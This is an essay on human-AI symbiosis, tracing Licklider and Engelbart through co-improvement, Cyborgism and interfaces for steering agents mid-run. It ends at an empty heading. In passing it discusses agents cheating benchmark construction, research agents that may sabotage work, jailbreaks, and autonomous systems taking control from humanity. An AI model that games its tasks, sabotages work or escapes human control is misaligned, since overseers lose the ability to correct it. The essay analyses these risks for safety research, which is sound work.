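# Human-AI symbiosis: working in close feedback loops as AI grows more capable

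## What human-AI symbiosis means and where the idea came from

Human-AI symbiosis is a lasting working partnership in which a person and an AI system each shape and improve what the other does. The idea dates from 1960, when it was about scientists and the computers of the time. Its defenders today want researchers, programmers, doctors and others to work back and forth with AI systems continuously, so that people keep a real part in the work as the systems get better. The main alternative is to give an AI system a task and leave it alone until it finishes.

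### One task, three ways of working

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much noise people can tolerate and still understand speech. Six laboratories have tested this and plotted how much listeners understood against the ratio of speech to noise, but each defined that ratio differently, so the researcher has to convert the curves to a common measure before comparing them. The researcher has an AI system that can read the papers, write code and draw graphs.

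She can delegate, which means giving an AI system a task, leaving it to work, and checking the result afterwards. She sends one message with the six papers and a sentence about what she wants, and some time later she gets one back with a graph and a page of explanation. If the system mistook one laboratory's peak speech level for an average, that mistake is now part of the finished curve, and she will find it only if the curve looks wrong to her or she redoes the conversion.

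She can ask to approve each finished step instead. The system stops after pulling the numbers out of the papers, after converting them, after fitting the curves, and after writing up the comparison. Each time, she reviews the work and approves or rejects it, perhaps with a reason. She has a better chance of catching the peak-level mistake because she checks the conversion by itself. But the plan stays the same, and she can use what she knows about the subject only to object to finished work.

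In a close feedback loop, the person and the AI system see and correct each other's work while it is under way. Suppose a researcher is using an AI system to compare listening tests from several laboratories. The first laboratory's converted data points appear on her screen while the system is still working on the second's. She notices that they are oddly high, remembers that this laboratory used trained listeners, and tells the system. It separates trained from untrained listeners, then reports that training can't fully explain the difference, because another laboratory also trained its listeners and its points are low. She checks the word lists and finds that one laboratory tested people on spoken digits and the other on rare words. Her question has now changed to how much the choice of words matters. She and the system may exchange thirty or forty short messages in an afternoon, many of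 them guesses and half-finished graphs.

Steering means changing the goal or course of the work while it is under way, and it matters more here than the number of messages. If she had split the approval version into forty steps, she would have said yes forty times without being in a close loop, because the question would have stayed fixed and the system would never have corrected her. The close loop takes an afternoon of her time, while delegation took a few minutes plus the checking. To become a symbiosis, the arrangement has to last longer than one afternoon, long enough for her to learn where the system tends to slip and for her corrections to change how it handles the next set of papers.

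### Licklider's case for close coupling

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) recalled comparing six experimental measurements of how speech intelligibility varies with the speech-to-noise ratio. No two used the same definition of the ratio, so he needed several hours of calculation to get the data into comparable form. He then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider looked for a time-and-motion study of technical thinking and found nothing like one, so he kept a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. Keeping the record soon became the main thing he did, so he cut it back. The reduced record suggested that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs and telling an assistant how to plot them. He also noticed,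 with some embarrassment, that he chose what to work on largely by whether the clerical work was manageable.

Licklider based this on a rough diary of his own work, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. If the diary is accurate, a machine that did all the preparatory work instantly would have let him do between six and seven times as much (1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7). But the diary alone is not an argument for a close loop, because delegation would also get rid of the chores it lists.

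Licklider based his argument for coupling on how people used computers in 1960. A computer then worked on problems that somebody had formulated completely beforehand, and it halted when a case came up that the programmer had not foreseen. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 47 seconds to calculate an answer, which arrives as twenty feet of printed numbers and only suggests a tactic to explore further, but by then the battle is over. Licklider thought many scientific problems were similar, because the person cannot say what to ask next until the last answer is in. For these he wanted trial and error guided by intuition, with the computer revealing flaws in the reasoning along the way. He granted that symbiosis is unnecessary if a user can think a problem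 through in advance.

Part of this reasoning has aged. Current AI systems accept a goal in ordinary language and cope with many cases that nobody listed for them, so the halting machine is gone. The other part has held up better. The researcher with the six papers could not have delegated her final question, because she did not have it yet. (Whether a good enough system would have found that question without her is another matter, and much of the present dispute is about exactly that.)

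Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other, the tree to reproduce and the insect to eat. He distinguished symbiosis from two existing arrangements. In the first, the machine only extends a person's arm or eye. In the second, engineers try to build a fully automatic system, fall short, and leave people to do the rest. He observed that the people in such a system are there more to help than to be helped. Someone who spends the day approving steps that an AI system has planned and carried out is closer to this second arrangement than to symbiosis.

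Licklider divided the work fairly sharply. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, think of mechanisms, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also step in when something very improbable happened or the program had no routine that applied. Computers would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs, and do the routine work between decisions. They might also evaluate suggested courses of action where there was a basis for formal statistics. In diagnosis and pattern-matching, Licklider gave the computer "a clearly secondary status", so his text does not support Tong's (2026) reading, in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, of a "co-equal" partnership. He did write of thinking with a computer as one thinks with a colleague, but that line closes the battle example and is about how tightly the two must be coupled.

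Licklider did not expect this division of labor to last forever, either. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of what it does. Programs already proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, with similar errors. He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", and proposed symbiosis for the interim. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

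In the field's founding paper, Licklider presents symbiosis as a period of unknown length. He does not argue that people should keep their role permanently, so anyone who now holds that view needs their own argument for it.

### Engelbart's programme for raising human ability

Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, asked what else would have to change for people to benefit from working this closely with computers. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, credits Licklider with the term "man-computer symbiosis" and with the clearest general case for it. His own subject was the whole system people use to think about hard problems. He listed four means by which a culture extends what people can do: physical tools, which he called artifacts; language, including the concepts into which people divide the world; methods of organising work; and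 the training that makes the other three usable. A computer is only one artifact, and if its user's methods and training stay the same, most of the possible gain goes unused.

To show how much tools affect thinking, Engelbart and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and had to write larger when they hurried. Engelbart argued that a civilisation with only brick-pencils would have kept fewer records, done fewer calculations and probably arrived at different concepts. He also expected a better tool for handling symbols to change what people attempt.

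He illustrated the result with an architect working at a screen with a computer called the "clerk." The architect enters a line and an excavation appears in the hillside. He adjusts it, looks up a specification, and moves the building five feet. When he checks whether glare from the windows could blind drivers, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. This is a close feedback loop, though the architect does nearly all the correcting.

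Engelbart wanted to start with computer programmers, partly because it is easy to tell whether a program works, and partly because the researchers were programmers themselves. They could use each improvement to a programmer's tools in their own work, which would speed up the next improvement. He recommended letting groups of four to six people work freely on this, with little formal measurement in the first year. The plan is a precursor of what some AI researchers now call co-improvement, in which people and AI systems do AI research together so that both become more capable. But it was only a proposal, and Engelbart counted his report among the speculative ones that had no significant experimental results. The striking gains it describes, such as three people at linked screens doing the work of many more, come from a fictional demonstration.

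*Synthetic Expertise* (2022) points out that both men left the high-level thinking to people, and predicts that this was about to change. That summary is right but slightly too simple, because in one process in Engelbart's demonstration the computer holds "the executive seat", choosing what to ask the user next and composing the definition of a new concept from the answers.

Later writers used "symbiosis" more loosely. In *Human-AI Symbiosis*, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2021) survey research in which people compensate for an AI system's weaknesses, the system compensates for theirs, or each helps the other. Their use of the term covers even someone who labels images for a classifier. Only the last group, with feedback in both directions, is close to what Licklider meant.

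### Augmentation and synergy

Licklider described the benefits of the partnership in two different ways. In his summary he predicted that it would do intellectual work much more effectively than a person alone. In his introduction he hoped it would think as no human brain ever had and process data in ways no machine then known could. In 1960 few people needed to distinguish the two, because no computer could do the whole job by itself. The difference matters a great deal now that many can.

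Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give each its own name. *Augmentation* means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the person with AI does better than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. (Engelbart used "synergism" in the older sense of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.) With scores for accuracy, the two tests are:

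- augmentation: pair − person > 0
- synergy: pair − max(person, AI) > 0

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a person alone answers 70 correctly, an AI system alone answers 85, and the two together answer 80. This is augmentation, because the person scores ten points more with the system than alone. It is not synergy, because the system alone scores five points more than the pair. This could happen if the person has the final say and overrules the system fifteen times, correcting five wrong answers but changing ten right answers to wrong ones, for a net loss of five.

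Vaccaro and colleagues cite two real cases, one on each side of the line, from a single study in which people saw an AI system's prediction before giving their own answer.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | 85% | 80% | yes (+10) | no (−5) |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | yes (+14) | no (−4) |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | yes (+9) | yes (+9) |

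In the bird task the two tests give the same figure, as they always do when the person is better than the AI system, because both then compare the partnership with the person working alone. They give different figures only when the AI system is better alone. As AI systems improve, this is true of more tasks, and two people looking at the same result can more often disagree about whether the partnership worked. For example, a doctor may make fewer mistakes with an AI system than before, but more than the system would have made alone. The right test depends on whether leaving the work to the AI system is a real option. Vaccaro and colleagues note that for legal, ethical or safety reasons it sometimes is not, and then it may be enough to measure augmentation.

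By late 2026, AI systems can complete tasks that take skilled people many hours. A researcher can hand over an entire analysis, where a few years ago she could hand over a short piece of code. Autonomous AI, which carries a task through many steps without human input along the way, has become a practical alternative to working in a close loop with people. Defenders of the two approaches disagree on four questions. Does a person still improve the result when the AI system is already good at the task, as people in human-computer chess teams once did? Is a person's contribution worth the time spent waiting for it? Do people who work closely with AI systems gain skill and control over what they do, or gradually lose both? And if AI systems come to do better alone at nearly everything, can people keep a role that still affects the outcome?

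## The case for humans and AI improving together

Licklider expected machines to eventually stop needing human partners, so he only had to show that the partnership would be worth having for a while. Its present defenders have the harder job of explaining why anyone should build AI for close work with people when autonomous AI already does much of that work and keeps improving. Some argue from AI research itself, others from the knowledge of chefs and shopkeepers, the economics of technology, or the fear of losing control of AI. Any one of these arguments could be wrong without the others being wrong too.

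### Co-improvement and self-improvement

Self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems with little or no human involvement in the research. Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) think this is the wrong goal. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, they propose co-improvement, in which people build the first system and then work with it to improve it further.

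Weston and Foerster point out that a modest form of self-improvement is as old as machine learning. A neural network adjusts its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but people choose its data, objective and design. Since then researchers have handed more of these choices to AI systems. Models now write some of their own training data, set themselves tasks and score their own answers, and a few systems search for better network designs or rewrite code. The most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs a more capable successor, which designs the next one. They called this theoretical in December 2025. Eleven months later Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, wrote that the best systems' abilities in programming, mathematics and research had made it plausible, and that AI companies were starting to pursue it.

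Weston and Foerster want developers to deliberately train AI for joint research. AI got better at coding after developers put a great deal of effort into that skill, and Weston and Foerster expect the same of research collaboration if somebody builds the tests and training data for it. Person and system would together identify a problem, design the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that measures it, think of methods, plan and run the experiments, and analyze the errors. They would also collaborate on safety methods and the values a system should hold, computing infrastructure, deployment, writing up results, and group research, where AI would help structure people's debates. The collaboration is meant to produce better research and leave the people knowing more. Weston and Foerster contrast it with "AI scientist" systems that write finished papers automatically.

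They claim first that this is the faster way to very capable AI. Put as steps, the argument is:

1. The big advances in AI came when researchers found a new method and new data that suited each other, after much work and many dead ends.
2. AI systems cannot yet find such advances alone, and they are good at different things from people.
3. So people and AI systems working together will find the next advance sooner than AI systems working alone.

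For the first step, Weston and Foerster cite, among others, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and AlexNet, the neural network that learned to classify them. That step is hard to dispute, but the argument depends mainly on the second, which may not stay true. Weston and Foerster write that AI is "not mature enough yet" to improve itself fully, and they expect it to overtake people in more and more respects. Their claim about speed therefore covers a period of unknown length, just as Licklider's did. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) ranks the options the other way round for the longer run, arguing that fully autonomous self-improvement could bring the most dramatic gains, possibly faster than exponential ones. It adds that loops with people in them are arguably under way already, and that physical steps such as making better chips will slow any loop down. The two papers are compatible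 if Weston and Foerster are right about the present and *From AGI to ASI* is right about the longer run.

Weston and Foerster's second claim is that co-improvement is safer. An autonomous system aiming to "solve AI" might pursue a version of that goal that ignores human needs. People who take part in every step of the research can see where it is going and redirect it. Weston and Foerster also expect the partnership to fix faults in AI. They think jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, succeed because the model does not understand what is happening to it, so a more capable model would resist them better. A system with superhuman skill in machine learning theory might also help people design provably safe AI.

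However, more chances to intervene help only if people can use them. A researcher who cannot follow the method a system proposes may still veto it, but she has no good grounds for doing so. If co-improvement succeeds, Weston and Foerster expect it to lead to a superintelligence able to improve itself, which is also the goal of the self-improvement programme. Their safety claim is about how that system is developed, and it relies on the guidance people gave along the way still having its effect once the system can carry on without them.

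Weston and Foerster also envision a world in which humans are "always a necessary" part of decision-making. This is hard to reconcile with the expected result. If the finished system can improve itself, its progress does not require people, and they stay necessary only if a law or a company's rules make them so. Weston and Foerster may have such a rule in mind, but somebody would have to make it and keep it in force, and they say little about that. Conitzer argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. If he is right, nobody can yet say with much confidence how much a more careful route changes the outcome.

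### A first experiment on joint AI research

Weston and Foerster's position paper included no experiments. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, including Weston, 2026) has since tested one activity from their list, creating benchmarks. The researchers had an AI agent build ten test tasks for other research agents, measure how well several AI models did on them, and revise the tasks, for ten rounds. They wanted hard tasks, so low scores were a good result for the agent that built them. An agent can cheat by making the tasks impossible, so the same AI model, acting as judge, also checked each version and rejected any with faults.

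The researchers varied how much a person told the agent beforehand. The figures below are for a benchmark that tests whether an author's reply to a reviewer really answers the criticism. The agent runs on Muse Spark, a Meta model. The other two models shown were not used to build the benchmark.

| What a person provided | Muse Spark's score | Nemotron's score | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
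| Nothing (the agent chose its own subject) | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence saying what to test | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
| A detailed specification and a chosen set of sources | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The single sentence made little difference to two of the three models, while the detailed specification roughly halved their scores. On another benchmark, which tests recognition of research ideas that have already failed, Opus 5's score fell only from 90.7 with one sentence to 84.4 with the full specification. In a third case, the agent seemed to have stopped making progress after five rounds, so the researchers copied the run and gave one copy three instructions, such as setting the models a job lasting several hours. Muse Spark's final score was 64.2 on the version made with these instructions and 88.1 on the version made without them.

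The runs were small, and only one was fully unaided. That run produced a benchmark on a different subject, which may explain part of the gap. The detailed specification also came with hand-picked sources, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the instructions from that of the sources. More important here, people in the runs in the table delegated with a good brief, giving all their input before the agent started. Only the copied run tested help during the work, and that help was a single set of three instructions. Li and colleagues therefore have some evidence that people still improve this kind of AI research, but less evidence that they should do so in a close feedback loop. They expect the trends to change as models become more powerful.

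### The argument from local knowledge

In *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab gives reasons for human participation that do not depend on AI being immature. The argument begins with a chef working out a recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging goods and prices. Both use know-how that outsiders cannot easily see. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, because people have it without being able to put all of it into words. It is also local, since the next shop's customers want different things, and it changes with each day's results.

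The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the knowledge an economy needs lies with millions of people on the spot, and no planner can collect it in time to use it. Thinking Machines Lab stresses that a more intelligent planner would have failed too. It argues that a company that trains one model in one place and freezes it is in the same position, however intelligent the model is. The lab concludes that AI has to be as distributed as the knowledge, with each organisation adapting its own models, and has to work with the people who keep producing that knowledge.

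The lab's historical example is Toyota, long a master of automated production, which put expert craftsmen back on the line in 2014 to build skill and knowledge. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the change, explained that only people with the knowledge and skills themselves can teach a machine. This is decent support for the claim that good automation depends on people who understand the work. However, the lab does not say how many craftsmen Toyota needed or what the change achieved. Also, once a machine has learned from a craftsman, it can do what he taught it.

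Thinking Machines Lab concedes that in chess and mathematics, intelligence alone is enough and AI can advance rapidly without people. The goal, to win the game or prove the theorem, is fixed and can be stated in full. Nothing relevant is hidden, because the rules are the same everywhere and the whole board is in view. On this account, people have a part to play where the goal is still changing or where someone on the spot has information that the system lacks.

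This test is useful, but it applies to individual tasks, and most professions include some that pass and some that fail. Proving a given theorem meets both conditions, but deciding which theorem is worth proving does not, because mathematicians have no agreed written goal for that. The same is true of AI research. Making a model train faster on a fixed benchmark is a lot like chess, and Li and colleagues accept that AI can automate some work of that sort. Choosing what the benchmark should measure is less like chess. If the lab's test is right, Weston and Foerster's argument for a human role is good for some of the activities they list and weak for others.

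The argument assumes that AI cannot acquire the local knowledge itself. In October 2026 Unger, an economist at Stanford, and Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, described a "quiet gold rush" to record process traces, the intermediate steps people take to finish a piece of work. The company Mercor specialises in collecting these traces, and Meta studies its own employees. An AI system with enough of these records might not need the employee.

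That possibility weakens the support the argument draws from both Polanyi and Hayek. Polanyi was right that people cannot state everything they know, but a learning system can learn from what they do. A chef's small corrections to a sauce are examples of her skill even if she cannot explain them. Hayek's point is a strong objection to a model trained once, far away, but a much weaker one to a model that runs in the shop, records every sale and keeps learning, because that model also observes local conditions.

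Thinking Machines Lab anticipates this objection, arguing that AI should help an organisation cultivate its knowledge rather than only take a snapshot of it. A snapshot does go out of date. But suppose the shopkeeper can continuously adapt and correct her AI, as the lab wants. Each month it learns more of what she knows. After a few years her corrections may add very little, partly because of the lab's own tools. The argument from local knowledge seems to support having many different AI systems more than it supports keeping people in the work.

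Part of the case still holds. People can refuse to share what they know, and a worker who expects to lose her job because of the recording has good reason to keep her best tricks to herself. The shopkeeper also contributes choices as well as information. She may want the shop that makes the most money or one where pensioners stop for a chat, and perhaps she won't know which until she has tried both. An AI system might predict her choice correctly, but the choice is still hers to make, which is a reason to give her a say even if the shop would earn more without her.

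The lab extends its argument to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the values people want them to have. It would rather have many models that different people have shaped, and that disagree and compete with one another, than a single set of values from one developer. It admits that anyone who can reshape a model deeply can also reshape it to do harm, and offers research on safer models as its response. (It also offers a tool for customising models and is developing models for live interaction, so it stands to profit if its readers agree.)

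### Whether anyone can choose the direction of AI

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discussed Weston and Foerster's paper in issue 437 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, and called co-improvement "a sensible goal which may be hard to achieve". He pictured AI researchers who see automated AI research coming soon and write down how much saner the alternative would be. He asked whether they were grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist, and answered, "Perhaps." Clark doubts that wanting co-improvement is enough to achieve it, though he gives no technical reason why it should fail.

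Unger and Narayanan think this sort of doubt overstates how far technology follows a direction of its own. In their view, AI can develop in several directions, and total automation is only one. They think too much AI research goes into replacing people and too little into working with them, partly because of economic incentives and the intellectual culture of computer science. They do not object to automation as such, and they say people have sometimes opposed it out of narrow self-interest. But they consider the most extreme attempts to automate all human labor "deeply unpromising", technically and economically, and report that a small but growing number of businesses have changed course after disappointing results.

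Their argument also depends on the premise that more capable AI will not automatically be good at collaborating. They say that close work with people poses its own technical problems, such as making a system's intermediate steps clear enough for a person to join in, and that researchers who judge a system only by its final output tend to ignore these problems. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* makes the related but stronger claim that a tool cannot automate a task and collaborate on it at the same time, so its designers and users have to choose. If they aim for full automation and fall short, the tool also makes a bad collaborator, because it gets in the way of the expert who has to catch its errors.

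Unger and Narayanan illustrate the choice by imagining a different history of programming. In the real one, programmers published huge amounts of source code, the readable form of a program, along with records of how they changed it. Coding agents learned from these records and write source code, so programmers can read and correct their work. In their imagined history, nobody published source code, and coding agents learned to produce only the binary files that computers run. These agents might be just as capable, but programmers could not inspect their work, and Unger and Narayanan think the agents would replace programmers instead of extending what they can do. They say lawyers, doctors and many scientists are in something like that position now, because nobody has published comparable records of how their work gets done.

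The example shows that the same capability can reach people in a form that lets them take part or in one that shuts them out, but it doesn't show that people will take part when they can. Programmers can read what a coding agent writes, yet many still delegate the work. Unger and Narayanan note that companies mostly collect process traces to automate more jobs, though the same data could help build collaborative systems. Whether the records lead to automation or collaboration also depends on what people build with them and how employers use the product.

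Economists have argued about this for longer, as a question of public policy. In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, Acemoglu (2026) argues that forty years of digital technology increased inequality, and that AI can avoid repeating this only if people redirect it from excessive automation towards "pro-worker AI". The Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* replies that policymakers cannot know enough to do this. Even inventors may not foresee how their inventions will be used. Theodore Maiman called the laser a solution looking for a problem a few years after he invented it. To direct AI well, officials would have to predict whether workers will use a tool as an aid or a substitute, how it will affect productivity, how hiring will change across other firms, and which later inventions will depend on it.

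EIG's main example is the automatic telephone switch. It displaced women operators, many of whom were less likely to be working years later or found only worse-paid jobs. But younger women found work in other sectors without a significant fall in wages, and the switches led to modern telecommunications. EIG concludes that governments should help displaced workers and leave the technology alone. It adds that the largest AI companies could end up writing any rules for their own benefit.

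This is much the same argument that Thinking Machines Lab takes from Hayek, now directed at governments. It is a strong objection to officials sorting AI products into good and bad ones, but a weaker one to Unger and Narayanan, who propose a bottom-up approach that works through markets and mostly ask researchers to work on neglected problems. EIG accepts that governments shape innovation when they choose what research to fund. Part of the objection remains, though, because a laboratory that sets out to build a collaborative tool does not control how its customers use it either.

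There may also be a limit to how long it makes sense to try. *Steering Technological Progress* models the choice to guide innovation towards work for people, and finds that the case for it is stronger when social safety nets are inefficient. If technology makes labor less valuable, the case grows at first, but only up to a threshold. Narayanan makes a similar reservation in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He thinks AI will amplify what people can do, as he and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, "unless and until" some break such as recursive self-improvement changes the pattern. He therefore advises people to build skills, because if they assume that AI will replace them and it amplifies them instead, they will have missed the best time in history to learn. That is true, but somebody who spends five years on a skill and then finds that AI does it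 better alone has also lost something, so whether the advice is good depends on how likely each outcome is.

### Cyborgism

Some AI safety researchers had reached a similar proposal through different reasoning. In *Cyborgism*, NicholasKees and janus (2023) discussed how to use language models to speed up alignment research. OpenAI had recently published a plan in which automated research assistants would do more and more of this research while people supervised. NicholasKees and janus objected that building better assistants means building better autonomous agents, which they expected to take control away from humanity one day.

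The proposal depends on base models, which are language models that have only learned to predict how a text continues and have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The post says that, as a research assistant, such a model doesn't pursue goals, loses track of long documents, has a poor grasp of current facts and varies wildly in its output. It then argues that these traits can also be useful. A model with no goal of its own will follow any line of thought. It can start afresh when a person is stuck, take on many points of view and reason from false assumptions. Its variability is a fault if every answer has to be right, but an advantage to someone who wants only the best of fifty ideas.

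In *Cyborgism*, the person supplies the aims and the model supplies the range of thought. The main example is Loom, a program in which the user writes a passage and the model produces several continuations. Each can branch again, so the text grows as a tree. The user cuts the branches that go wrong and follows the promising ones, and with practice learns to predict what the model will do. Ideally, human preferences alone coordinate the thinking, so the feedback loop is close but lopsided. Weston and Foerster want the AI system to help choose the problem, while *Cyborgism* treats any aims that come from the machine as a danger.

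The safety argument also requires that the method help alignment research more than capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. The post offers a reason to hope so. Alignment research is wordy and philosophical and often lacks contact with experiment, while capabilities research proceeds largely by trial and error with quick results. A tool for thinking would then do more for the people who rely more on thinking. The authors do not put much weight on this, and they list three ways in which the plan could fail:

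- *It may not work well enough.* Much of the evidence is anecdotal, and researchers could spend their time building tools that nobody needs.
- *It may improve AI capabilities directly.* A more useful system is often one that does more by itself. The post compares a missile that its operator aims more carefully with one that has a computer to correct its own course. The second hits more often because the operator has handed over some of the aiming. It will also be tempting to record how people guide the model and then automate the guiding.
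- *Capabilities researchers may adopt the tools.* The authors call this the "weakest link". They could keep the tools inconvenient or secret, but the better the tools work, the less such barriers are likely to hold.

The temptation to record and automate the human part of the work was a prediction in 2023, and it fits the trade in process traces fairly closely. This temptation is a problem for every version of the case for working together, because each exchange between a person and an AI system can become training data for a system that works alone. The authors say that people must be willing to give up a line of work or close the project if the risks become too great.

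Other parts of *Cyborgism* have aged less well. Its approach was meant to keep AI from having goals at all, but most people now use systems that developers have trained to pursue goals over long tasks. Someone who uses only base models has to do without much of what AI can do. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a later agenda from the same community, assumes that swarms of agents will work on their own for days or weeks. It addresses how people can understand and guide the agents' research when the agents may lack taste or tacit knowledge, or may even sabotage the work.

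### Output, safety and agency

Defenders of human-AI symbiosis often make three claims together: the results are better, the process is safer, and people keep their agency, meaning their ability to form their own aims and make decisions that affect the outcome. Weston and Foerster write "faster, and more safely" and also describe a future in which people always take part in decisions. These claims are best considered separately, because any of them could be true while the others are false, and an experiment that tests one may provide no evidence about the others.

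The claim about output is the easiest to test. Researchers can give the same task to a person and an AI system in a close loop, to the system with a good brief, and to the system alone, and then compare quality, cost and time. If the system is already better than the person, the partnership has to beat the system alone to pass the test of synergy that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. Li and colleagues' experiment is evidence only about output, because it measured how hard the benchmarks were and not whether the AI system was safer or the person had more say.

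Claims about safety require evidence about harm. Researchers would need to know how often people in the loop notice that a system has gone wrong, whether they can stop it, and whether the systems they help build behave better afterwards. The worst outcomes may be rare or years away, so even a hundred successful projects would be weak evidence of safety. Better output could even reduce safety if faster research brings dangerous systems sooner. Two of the three failures that *Cyborgism* lists are based on this worry.

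To measure agency, researchers have to look at who decides. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, suggests studying when people hand control to AI agents and how easily they can take it back. People may hand over control because the model is good, the task is low-risk or they face pressure from competitors. Researchers would learn more by finding cases where the person's aims differed from the system's suggestions, and checking which the result followed, than by counting approvals, which would be poor evidence of who decided.

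Weston and Foerster's argument is attractive partly because a laboratory that believes co-improvement is both faster and safer does not have to choose between these goods. If autonomous research becomes faster, a laboratory that keeps people in the loop for safety will progress more slowly than it could, and it will have to consider what its rivals do. Conitzer analyses a choice of this kind as a game in which two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement while the other is deciding too. Keeping human agency can also mean more mistakes, such as the five extra wrong answers in the invented test of 100 questions. A person might reasonably accept those mistakes to keep the final say over her own affairs, but if she is a doctor and the questions are about her patients, the patients may disagree.

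## How a close feedback loop is built

People can keep a say in joint work with an AI only if they can follow the work and change it before it ends. This depends on the developers' choices about what the system displays, when it accepts corrections, how it decides whether to ask or act, and what its training rewards. If people only delegate tasks to a system, its developers can neglect nearly all of these choices, because users judge the system by the final result.

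### What the person can see

Unger and Narayanan complain that most current agents hide their intermediate steps, or take steps that make little sense to users because the agents work so differently from a person. They want "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties, along with drafts and partial results.

*The role of developer skills in agentic coding* describes an agent that was dealing with a problem in Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. The agent assumed that the settings for the processor type were wrong and changed them. The actual cause was that somebody had copied in a folder of add-on code built for the wrong type of processor. The developer had seen this problem many times, so they caught the mistake quickly and redirected the agent. This would have been even easier if the agent had stated its assumption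 before acting on it. But a beginner might have found that assumption reasonable, so showing an agent's assumptions helps only people who know enough to judge them.

Unger and Narayanan think the main obstacle is the shortage of process traces (records of how work was done) outside programming. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings may learn to produce a new one in a similar style, but it can't explain the sketches and revisions behind it because nobody recorded those for the originals. Even with better records, a system could learn to describe the steps a lawyer takes while reaching its own answer in some other way. This problem gets worse if the models' actual reasoning becomes harder to read.

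*Own the Outer Loop* points out that an agent working for hours makes many decisions, and that not all of them get recorded. Recording all three hundred and displaying them in order would hardly help, because the person doesn't have time to read them. She needs to see first the few assumptions that would change the result if they were wrong. When the system asks her to choose between options, she also needs some idea of the consequences of each. Before asking the speech researcher whether to exclude the trained listeners, for example, the system should tell her that doing so would remove a third of the data and that the two curves would no longer differ.

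Some interfaces show alternatives instead of reasons. Loom, the branching text program from *Cyborgism*, lets the person select from the model's ideas. NicholasKees, who co-wrote that post, later worked with Sofia Vanhanen to present Pantheon, an interface where the person types out a train of thought and several AI characters comment on it or ask questions. Both interfaces suit the early part of a project, when many half-right ideas are useful, but they don't help much with checking whether a calculation is correct.

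### When the person can step in

A user who spots a mistake immediately may still be unable to correct it without ending the run. In the usual turn-based setup, she sends a message and the system works until it has a complete reply. If she notices after three minutes that an agent has misunderstood her, she can either let it finish or stop it and start again.

tianpan.co's *Mid-Flight Steering* (2026) explains why many products offer nothing better than a stop button. The connection between the user's screen and the server carries one request and one answer, so breaking it off ends the work too. To let a person redirect a run that continues, a system needs three things:

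- a connection that stays open in both directions
- an identity for the run, so that a message reaches the right one
- a place on the server where the message waits until the agent can read it

An agent works through a series of actions, such as opening a file or running a program, and reads waiting messages between them. Unless the feedback loop is designed to prevent it, a correction tends to arrive one action too late. This delay matters if the agent was deleting a file, though it may not if the agent was only reading one.

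In January 2026, OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that programmers run from the command line, gained Steer Mode, which lets users steer it mid-turn. According to *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI* (2026), the feature arrived over three days and later became the default. Unger and Narayanan call the continual steering in today's coding agents "primitive". They describe the older kind of human in the loop as someone who stands at the starting line and then waits at the finish.

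How often a person can steer such an agent depends on how long its actions take. If she delegates a whole 20-minute run, she can correct it only at the end. If the run consists of forty half-minute actions, she can also step in at any of the 39 points between them. But if one action is a ten-minute calculation, a correction she sends one minute into it won't reach the agent for another nine minutes.

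Speed also affects how people work. Unger and Narayanan compare a slow agent to someone who leaves the room for 20 minutes to think every time you ask a question. You can delegate to such a person, but you can't really have a conversation. At present, users choose between chatbots that answer quickly but superficially and agents that work thoroughly but interrupt the exchange. Many programmers report that supervising agents has left them overloaded and unable to reach a state of flow, or absorbed concentration. Unger and Narayanan hypothesize that much faster agents could restore that flow. But a faster agent also produces more for the programmer to review, so it could just as easily make the overload worse.

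### The interaction model

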